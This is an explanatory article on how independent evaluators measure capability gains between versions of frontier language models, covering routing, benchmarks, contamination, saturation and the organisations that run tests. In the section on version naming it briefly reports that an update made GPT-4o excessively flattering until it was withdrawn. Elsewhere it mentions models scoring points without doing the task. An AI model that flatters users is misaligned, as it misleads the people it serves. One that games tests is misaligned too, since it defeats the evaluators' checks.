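# Measuring capability gains across versions of frontier language models: how independent evaluators do it

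## What it means to compare two versions, and who does it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting the network's internal numbers until the predictions are good. The resulting model can translate, answer exam questions and write software, and recent ones also work from pictures and sound. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers release a new version every few months, nearly always with a table of scores and a claim that it is more capable than the last one.

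Third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, check claims of capability gains by giving the older and newer models the same tests and reporting the difference. It is often unclear, however, which two things they should compare.

### One name, several models

A version is one specific released model. Developers usually give each version a technical identifier, but the public mostly sees a product name. The identifier gpt-4-0613, for example, refers to the GPT-4 model that OpenAI dated June 13, 2023, one of several models named GPT-4. Anthropic released two different models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second on October 22, 2024.

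With GPT-5, the name no longer identified a single model. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model that works through hard ones in steps before answering, and a router, which is software that picks between the two for each message. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools the answer will need and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Users who reach their usage limit get a smaller "mini" version of whichever model the router would have picked. Subscribers to the most expensive plan can also choose GPT-5 pro, which works on a question for longer still. A ChatGPT user in August 2025 could therefore have had an answer from any of four models, or five if GPT-5 pro counts as a separate one.

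The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI keeps training GPT-5's router on live signals, including when users switch models by hand, so the same question may go to a different model a few months later. Earlier in 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, GPT-5's predecessor in ChatGPT, excessively flattering, then withdrew it, all without changing the model's name. When OpenAI published its comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5, it had to specify that it meant the GPT-4o in ChatGPT as of August 2025. The company planned to combine GPT-5's parts into a single model, but GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still came in instant, thinking and pro modes.

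Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, followed the whole GPT family through its public documents and concluded that "the model" and "the deployed system" are no longer easy to separate. GPT-3, from 2020, was a text completer, and its users had to supply the instructions and often a few worked examples. Later models took instructions in plain language, then images and speech, then tools such as web search. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT therefore includes the effects of the router, the tools, the safety training and the interface, as well as any gains in the underlying model. For this reason, Afridi and colleagues do not produce a single scorecard.

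An evaluator can test the product as its users meet it, in which case the score applies to the whole product, or test a named model through the developer's API, an interface that lets outside software send prompts to a model chosen by its identifier. Calling a named model bypasses the router, and benchmark evaluators mostly take this approach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ties its results to model identifiers and leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally frame a conversation) empty. It tests the chat version of each model and not the base model, which is the raw text predictor before its developer has trained it to follow instructions. This is the right choice for finding out what a version can do, but it is a worse guide to what a subscriber will usually get.

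### The working vocabulary

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to many models to compare their scores. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of postgraduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with one point for each correct answer. A *battery* is a group of benchmarks that an evaluator runs together to cover several abilities. The text battery of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, combines coding, systems administration, expert and abstract reasoning, and text-based adventure games.

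The *harness* is the software around the model during a test. It supplies prompts, tools and memory, and collects the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to repair a reported fault in a real software project, the harness lets the model open files, change them and run the code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses "scaffold" for much the same thing, and reports that the best scaffolds from outside developers reliably improve results on software tasks. *Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI ran its published GPT-5 tests at the "high" setting, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

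A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition problems, was close to saturation when Epoch AI added practice versions of the AIME, a harder American mathematics contest. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. If the data includes a MATH problem with its solution, the model may simply reproduce the solution. To guard against this, an evaluator can use a *held-out set*, which consists of test questions kept from the public and from developers. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that Scale held the data back so that no model would have seen it.

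### Who does the testing

Eight organisations outside the AI laboratories account for much of the published work on new models, and what they produce differs a good deal.

- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) writes its own benchmarks and runs a public dashboard that ranks models on text, vision and risky behaviour; it has also published a battery modelled on human cognitive abilities.
- Epoch AI maintains a searchable database of benchmark results and a capability index, a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.
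- Artificial Analysis, a company, publishes an index of its own, the Intelligence Index, next to measurements of each model's price and speed.
- ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, makes the ARC-AGI series of puzzles and games, which people can solve without special training, and verifies new models' scores on tasks it keeps private.
- METR, a nonprofit whose initials stand for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, estimates time horizons: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
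- Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models, vote for the better answer, and so generate a ranking.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models for abilities that bear on national security and public safety, such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and working without supervision.
- The US government's centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does similar work on American models and also assesses foreign ones.

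The US centre has had three names, so older documents may call it something else. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. In 2026 it took its current name, which is also the title of its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. As CAISI, it completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

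Neither government body is much help to someone who wants to know whether one version beats another. The UK institute had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its trends report, and it repeats each task ten times per model unless it states otherwise. But it publishes the results as trends, says it does not mean to compare specific models or developers, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. The US centre did publicly assess individual models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, but it later stopped publishing these reports. Independent en Español reported in *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* that Congress began asking why in August. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

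### Running a test and collecting a score

Two tables of benchmark scores can look identical but be produced differently. One organisation may have run every model through the same test under the same settings, or someone may have collected the scores from leaderboards, papers and launch announcements, where different people produced them in their own ways.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Artificial Analysis, ARC Prize, METR and both government bodies belong mainly to the first kind, since the scores they publish come largely from tests they ran. CAIS says in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that its dashboard compares like with like for this reason. Vals AI, a company that tests models on finance, software and similar work, runs all its own evaluations and advertises the same advantage on its home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Arena also gathers its own data, but it has no answer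 key, and its rankings record voters' preferences.

Epoch AI runs its own tests and also collects scores from others, and it keeps the two in separate tables. For its own runs, it uses Inspect, an open-source testing framework written by the UK AI Security Institute. It holds settings constant across models, repeats most tests several times, and for most of its benchmarks publishes logs showing the model's answers and how the software scored them. For other benchmarks, it takes outside scores, preferably from the benchmark's official leaderboard, and records where each came from. For these scores, it relies on the benchmark's makers to have checked the submissions.

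Epoch AI collects outside results partly because some tests would be prohibitively expensive to run itself. An outside organisation also can only test models it has access to, and Epoch AI has no runs of its own for PaLM or Gopher, two older systems that Google and DeepMind used only internally. A record built only on in-house tests would have gaps, mostly in the early years.

The footnotes to OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement show the trouble with collected scores. For SWE-bench Verified, the company used a fixed subset of 477 tasks. Some figures differ slightly from those in an earlier OpenAI post because the earlier ones came from a previous edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. On another test, OpenAI found that the standard automatic grader often mis-scored answers and that a different one did better. It also warned readers not to compare mathematics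 scores obtained with tools to scores obtained without them. These choices and disclosures are reasonable, but people who copy the numbers into a table tend to leave out the footnotes. Epoch AI had a related problem when its own average for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond came out well below the published figure. It suspects different settings but could not identify the cause, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and other details.

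Evaluators who run a test themselves remove differences in procedure between models, but questions may still have leaked into the training data, and the answer key may still contain mistakes. Epoch AI is confident that its scores are accurate for its own settings, but warns that they may not carry over to others.

### From a higher score to a greater ability

When a new version scores higher, what has to be true before anyone may say that it can do more?

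Suppose the old version answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and the new one 70. The new one may be better at the subject, but the evaluator may also have run it at a higher reasoning effort or given it a calculator. It may have seen some of the questions in training. The old version may have known the answers but lost points for writing them in the wrong format. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer outside the required format, and some weak models score below random guessing because of it. The ten-question gap could also be luck if the versions' answers vary from run to run. Even if the evaluator rules out all of these explanations, the result covers only 100 questions of one type, and may be weak evidence of the ability the benchmark is named after.

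So the claim "it can do more" holds up when the evaluator has ruled out the other explanations, or at least shown that they are too small to account for the gap. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose tests that call on the ability in question and on which neither version scores close to zero or close to full marks.
2. Get access to both versions, on terms that leave the evaluator free to publish what it finds.
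3. Fix the conditions, meaning the exact model identifiers, prompts, harness, tools and reasoning effort, and write them down.
4. Run the tests, more than once where the answers vary.
5. Check the questions for errors and leaks, and read the answers for signs that the model got its points without doing the task.
6. Work out whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
7. Combine the results of several tests, if the claim is about general ability and not one skill.
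8. Set the gain against earlier ones, to see whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

In practice, evaluators return to earlier steps. A strange answer in the logs may turn out to come from a fault in the harness, and then they have to rerun the test on both versions.

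## Choosing tests of reading and reasoning

An evaluator who picks an unsuitable test can learn nothing about the difference between two versions, even if every later step is done correctly. Many well-known tests of reading and reasoning are now unsuitable, and some became so within a year or two of their release.

### What makes a test worth running

A useful test leaves room for the best models to improve their scores. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was once hard for language models, but by the start of 2025 the best ones scored over 90% on it, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Scores this close to the maximum can hide differences between models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

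The questions should also be hidden to guard against contamination, although outsiders then cannot check them for mistakes. Even hidden questions do not stay completely secret, because every score reveals something about them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions on the same 100 private puzzles had given out about 10,000 scores.

Evaluators need tests that a computer can mark, because marking thousands of answers by hand for every new model is impractical. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but random guessing scores 25% on average when there are four options. Short exact answers are harder to guess, but the software must recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer, and evaluators often use another language model for this.

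A human baseline makes a score meaningful if the evaluator reports who the people were and how much time they had. The score also has to reflect the ability the evaluator wants to measure, which no statistic can guarantee. For example, a model may answer a question about a famous novel from memory rather than from the text provided, in which case the question does not test reading.

### Reading: from a paragraph to a long document

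Early comprehension tests used short passages. In SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, a model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and either picks out the words that answer a question or reports that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. Answering these questions mostly requires finding the right sentence, and models became very good at it. According to Stanford HAI, the leading models have matched or passed people on several long-running tests, including SuperGLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks.

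MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU because it was harder, but it has also become too easy for the best models. In early 2026 the top 15 models all scored above 87%, and the best scored 91.2%. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, ranked third at 89.3%, ahead of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have got worse since o1, so the remaining differences between top scores are probably a poor guide to which model is more capable.

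Developers have meanwhile enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Stanford HAI, it has grown almost 30-fold a year since mid-2023, and some models now accept a million tokens (words or parts of words), enough for several books. Evaluators can test this by hiding one sentence in a very long text and asking the model for it, a method known as the needle-in-a-haystack test. Models eventually achieved perfect scores. But like SQuAD, which uses shorter texts, the test only requires finding an answer that is in the text, so a model can pass without having followed the text.

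Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) designed the questions in *LongBench v2* so that a search would not answer them. They hired 97 students and graduates, who supplied documents they had read or used and wrote four-option questions about them. One kind of question asks for the killer in a detective novel. Another gives the model a vocabulary book for a language it has not learned and asks for a translation. If three fast language models all answered a question correctly, the writer had to make it harder. A human reviewer with a search function then tried the question, and sent it back if they found the right answer within three minutes. The finished test has 503 questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000.

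The reviewers scored 53.7%. The best model that answered directly got 50.1%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7%. These scores don't show that o1-preview reads better than people do, because the reviewers could give up after 15 minutes on texts that take hours to read, and the three-minute rule had already removed the questions they found easy. The baseline shows how well an educated person does with a search box and 15 minutes. The comparison between the models is more useful, and it suggests that a long-document score depends partly on reasoning and not only on how much text a model can hold.

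Scores on long-text tests also depend on a model's prior knowledge. Stanford HAI cites research that tried to separate that knowledge from the ability to use the long text. A model that ranked seventh on raw scores came first when only that ability counted. Other research in the same survey found that models handle a single lookup well but struggle to find several matching pieces of information, or to apply a condition throughout a long document, which a person scanning the text would find easy.

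Two LongBench v2 scores may also come from different sets of questions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives results for all 503 questions and for a filtered set of 416. The filter removes 40% of the questions about code and a third of those about tables and other structured data, but none of those about long conversations. A model that is good with conversations could score several points higher on the filtered set without having improved.

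Artificial Analysis used to run its own long-document test, AA-LCR (for "long context reasoning"), but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test as a legacy evaluation in version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. The index now includes GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks in ten fields. Each task asks for a free-form answer based on a long PDF file, and a language model gives credit only if the answer meets every requirement on a list. Artificial Analysis allows no tools and runs every task five times. The all-or-nothing rule leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but the tasks are public, so models may have trained on them.

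A text can also be long because the model keeps adding to it. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) has models play 25 text adventures that Infocom published, mostly in the 1980s. The player reads a description, types a command and reads what happens, and a game can take a person more than 30 hours. A model gets up to 500 turns. On every turn it receives the whole history of the game, which can pass 100,000 tokens, and it has no notepad, map or other tool. It may go back to any earlier point, as people do with saved games. The games' own points partly reward exploration, so the researchers marked the puzzles and events needed to finish each game. The score is the share of these that the model reaches, averaged over the 25 games.

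Each model plays once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in its prompt. OpenAI's o3 got 30.9% of the way without hints and 60.4% with them. Its successor, GPT-5, got 37.8% and 70.0%, and Claude Opus 4.1 got 33.9% and 68.0%. The booklets contain cryptic, graded hints and no walkthrough, so a model still has to work out which hint fits its situation. Models sometimes clearly failed to use the text. In *Zork I*, they misidentified the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most climbed a cliff and could not get down, although they only had to reverse moves that were still in the history.

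TextQuests is closer than a set of questions to the hours-long work people want models to do. But it provides weaker evidence for comparing two versions, because there is only one run per setting, so the gain from o3 to GPT-5 is based on 25 games played once. The games are also old, and solutions are easy to find online. The low scores without hints suggest that the models were not simply reciting them, but this could change with a later version.

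### Exams that need knowledge

GPQA Diamond comes from a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% of the full set right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Specialists in the right field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Diamond is the 198 questions that both checking specialists got right and most non-specialists got wrong. Because the selection kept questions on which specialists did well, 65% is the wrong baseline for Diamond.

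GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. In its GPT-5 announcement in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 pro scored 88.4% without tools, missing about 23 questions. Each question is worth half a percentage point, and two models near that level may differ by only four or five questions. Artificial Analysis now lists the test as legacy.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models kept scoring near the maximum on existing tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. Examples include how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports and which syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm are closed. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short answer, which OpenAI's o3-mini checks against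 the answer key. Around 14% include a picture. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public ones. HLE has no conventional human baseline because no one is an expert in all its subjects.

Before a question for Humanity's Last Exam could go to human review, several of the best models of the time had to fail it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. The first scores were therefore low by design. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%, while o3-mini got 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues warn that small movements near zero are weak evidence of progress. Comparisons that start from GPT-4o will also overstate the gain, because the questions were chosen partly for the failures of models of its generation. Comparisons between two versions released after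 the exam do not have this problem.

Stanford HAI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) rose by 30 points in a year. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* gave scores of 45.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from GPT-5.5, and 46.8% for Claude Fable 5. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so on these figures progress has been fast but slower than they expected. Models are unlikely to reach 100%, if only because some answers in the key are wrong. Artificial Analysis has replaced the full exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a selection of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions.

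### Puzzles that need hardly any

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to depend as little as possible on what the test-taker already knows. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the first in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making objects fall, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only everyday notions of objects, counting and shape. People need about 30 seconds per task, and the first two people to try the 100 private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

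For years, computers were far worse. The best score rose from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while developers scaled up their language models by a factor of more than 10,000. Later in 2024, competition entrants reached 53.5% with systems that adapt to each puzzle during the test. A preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76%, at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% with far more computing, at about $20,000 per task. The o3 that OpenAI released the following year scored 53% at its medium setting.

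ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A task may combine several rules, or consist of steps that each depend on the result of the last. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept those that at least two of them could solve. Averaged over the final tasks, 75% of human attempts succeeded. The released version of o3 scored 53% on the old test and 3% on the new one. ARC Prize treats scores below 5% as noise, and all models scored below that in the first months, so evaluators could not use ARC-AGI-2 to tell models apart either.

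*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December article on the news site Paktechstan, reports that four teams in that year's competition passed 85% on the private tasks, with a top score of 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Competition entries are built to solve these puzzles, so their scores do not show what a version of a general-purpose model can do.

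By then ARC Prize had begun to doubt that the puzzles were still new to the models. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta, using the correct ARC colour for each number. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer could make the hidden tasks largely familiar to a model without having seen them, by generating millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on them.

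ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games whose hidden tasks deliberately differ from the public ones. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, chooses an action, such as a key press or a click on a cell, and then sees what changed. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations, 55 are used by ARC Prize to test commercial models, and 55 are reserved for its competition.

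The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a good but not exceptional human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped for levels where it beats the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Because of the squaring, blind trial and error earns almost nothing, and a model that finishes can still score low. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last is worth a third of the total.

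ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten untrained members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. An average person would not score 100%, however, because full marks require playing about as efficiently as the middle-ranked person among those who finished the level.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only with a special test setup. Scores fell back towards zero with each new generation of the test, as the table shows.

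| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | – | Chollet and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | 33.6% | – | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | – | *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | – | – | 0.20% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | – | – | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-6 Astra (standard harness) | – | – | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

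Researchers disagree about which ability the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects. ARC Prize made the games wait for the player to move because it wanted to test reasoning, not perception. It argues that Opus 4.6 could already read the grid, because in one game the model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. The Duke example does not quite settle the question, because a harness can help a model with perception as well as planning. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% even with the same harness.

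### Why one kind of score does not predict the other

A model may miss a question on Humanity's Last Exam because it lacked a fact or because it reasoned badly, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score. A missing fact is a much less likely cause of failure on an ARC puzzle. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between how well people did on the puzzles and their reported occupation or experience with mathematics, programming and puzzles. A new version of a model can therefore improve on the exam simply by knowing more, but it is harder to improve on the puzzles that way unless the developer has trained the model on similar ones.

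As language models approached 90% on MMLU, they made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. The program that won the 2020 ARC competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations and had no other knowledge, so it could not have read the questions in GPQA Diamond. Yet it scored 17.0% on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's o1-pro at its low setting, a far more knowledgeable system, scored 23.3%.

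More recent models show the same split. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, got low scores on simple two-dimensional games. OpenAI attributed much of this to the test settings. ARC Prize's more general explanation is that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of knowledge and where answers could be checked exactly during training, as in mathematics and science exams but not in games with unknown rules. ARC Prize makes the games, so it has an interest in this explanation, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% suggests that the weakness was less lasting than it looked in March. Still, an evaluator who had given GPT-5.6 Sol only one of the two kinds of test would have badly misjudged how it would do on the other.

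## Choosing tests of mathematics and perception

GPT-5.6 Sol's success with an open problem in mathematics and its low scores on simple games fit a wider pattern. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* says that the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, found in February 2026 that models had improved rapidly at mathematics but still struggled to count the objects in an image. Evaluators therefore have trouble finding a mathematics test that the best models have not already mastered. Hard perception tests are plentiful, but on some of them every model scores close to chance, and on others a model can answer without the picture.

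### From school contests to unsolved problems

MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, divided into five levels of difficulty. A model may reason at any length, but the software marks only its final answer, usually a number or a formula. Hendrycks's team gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

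GPT-4o scored 60.3% on MATH and o1 scored 94.8%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). A year later, scores were close to the maximum even on Level 5, the hardest problems, where GPT-5 scored 98.1% and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 mini scored 97.9%. The two models almost certainly differ in mathematical ability, but this test can no longer measure the difference. The problems have also been public since 2021. Epoch AI warns of contamination on Level 5 in particular, because many models have had extra training on mathematical material that may overlap with it.

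The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong school students three hours to solve 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and lucky guesses are rare. New exams come out each year, so evaluators can use questions more recent than a model's training data. But with only 15 questions, each one is worth almost 7 percentage points. Epoch AI uses 45 questions from practice exams by OTIS, an American training programme for olympiad contestants, and has most models answer all of them 16 times.

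On the real 2024 AIME papers, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the questions and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also got o1 to 93% by generating 1,000 attempts at each question and using a scoring program to choose among them, so a table entry labeled only "o1, AIME" could be either number. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 papers without tools, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. On the practice papers, GPT-5.2 reached 96.1%, missing fewer than two questions in 45 on average. In about 15 months, the AIME had gone from very hard to nearly useless for comparing the best models.

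Epoch AI built FrontierMath to last longer. The first three tiers, published in November 2024, have 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate level to the beginnings of research. OpenAI paid for them. Mathematicians wrote original problems, each with one definite answer that a program can check. In one of the few public problems, the model must construct a polynomial of degree 19 with some unusual properties. Software can't easily mark a construction described in prose, so the model must also report the polynomial's value at 19, a 25-digit number too long to guess. Models may write and run code as they work. Epoch AI publishes transcripts for only ten questions, to keep the rest out of training data.

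No model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath's problems when the benchmark came out. On the first three tiers, OpenAI reported scores of 26.3% for GPT-5 and 40.3% for GPT-5.2, four months later. Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the last problem left unsolved by earlier models. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after releasing it.

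Those two Tier 4 scores come from slightly different sets of questions, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Some of the failures in 2025 may therefore have been due to errors in the answer key, but such errors cannot account for most of a rise of more than 90 points.

Now that Tier 4 is used up, the remaining step is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. This is possible because verifying that an object has the required properties is often far easier than finding one. No answer can leak until somebody solves the problem and publishes the solution. However, such a set is poorly suited to comparing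 two versions, because most models will solve none of the problems, and a single success could reflect a lucky attempt or good hints from the prompt writer as much as a more capable model.

### What a final answer leaves out

A model can get an AIME question right by working out the first few cases, spotting a pattern and assuming, without proof, that it continues. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write full proofs, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Expert human markers graded each proof out of seven points, as olympiad judges would. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points, and every other model got less than 5%, although several of those models were already doing well on final-answer contests.

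According to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), the best models could earn gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad by October 2025 when given hours to think. But grading proofs is expensive to repeat for each new release. Markers have to be good mathematicians, need an agreed scheme for partial credit, and should not know which model wrote which proof. Evaluators can have a language model do the marking, but it may accept a fluent argument with a gap in its reasoning.

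Formal verification removes the need for a marker's judgment. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct, but it may prove the wrong statement, because somebody has to translate the original problem into Lean and a small mistake can make the problem easier. When Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people had first translated the problems by hand. A Lean score also depends partly on how well a model writes Lean. An older version that can work out a proof but cannot write it in Lean gets no credit, so some of a newer version's gain may come from better programming.

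Neither method tests whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, a task that takes up a good deal of a research mathematician's time. Every benchmark in this chain starts with a question that a person has already judged interesting and, except for the open problems, solvable. The available evidence of this ability is indirect. Epoch AI now tracks mathematics preprints whose writers disclose that they used AI, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes AI's role in them as growing. This shows that mathematicians find the models useful, but a disclosure does not necessarily reveal who had the idea.

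### Five kinds of seeing

The Center for AI Safety splits perception into embodied reasoning, navigation, mental visualisation, intuitive physics and puzzle solving. Its dashboard uses one benchmark for each and ranks models by their average score. Gemini 3 Pro took first place in vision when it came out in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 came second a week later.

The benchmark for embodied reasoning is ERQA, which Google released with its Gemini Robotics models. Embodied reasoning means the judgments a robot would need to make about the things around it. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) describes ERQA's 400 multiple-choice questions as dealing with spatial relations, trajectories, actions and the state of a task. Some questions include several images. One shows a suitcase with coloured lines drawn over it, and the model has to pick the line along which the zip should move.

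*Seeing Across Views* (2025) argues that ERQA is bad at telling models apart. GPT-4o scored 46.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 43.1%, a difference of about 12 questions. Most models tested scored between 40% and 50% on most question types. The questions may be poor, or models of that generation may have been about equally bad at the skill. The second explanation looks better in hindsight, since OpenAI reported 65.7% for GPT-5. Either way, ERQA could not have distinguished two versions from 2024.

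The navigation benchmark, MindCube, tests whether a model can build a picture of a whole scene from a few partial views. For example, a model might see photographs of a group of objects from different sides and must work out what would be to its left if it stood at one camera position and turned around. People score about 95% on a subset of the questions, according to Epoch AI. Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 38.8% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5. The full benchmark has 21,154 questions, but many researchers use a 1,040-question selection called MindCube-Tiny, so an evaluator has to check which version a score refers to.

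SpatialViz-Bench tests mental visualisation with 1,180 questions about rotating objects, folding paper, working out the hidden inside of a solid and predicting how parts will move. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* reports a human score of about 82% and far lower scores for models. A program generates the questions, so they are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Epoch AI's scores come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so anyone comparing newer model versions has to run the test.

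Apple's SPACE, another test of spatial reasoning, shows progress between versions more clearly. GPT-4o scored 43.8% on a subset of it, and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in the Center for AI Safety's own tests, according to Khoja and Hiscott. People average 88.9%.

IntPhys 2, from Meta, tests intuitive physics by asking models to judge whether the events in short videos are physically possible. For instance, an object may pass behind a screen and not come out on the other side. People are almost always right. Khoja and Hiscott reported that, as of October 2025, the best models did only slightly better than chance, so IntPhys 2 could not be used to distinguish between models, as was the case with ARC-AGI-2 in its first months.

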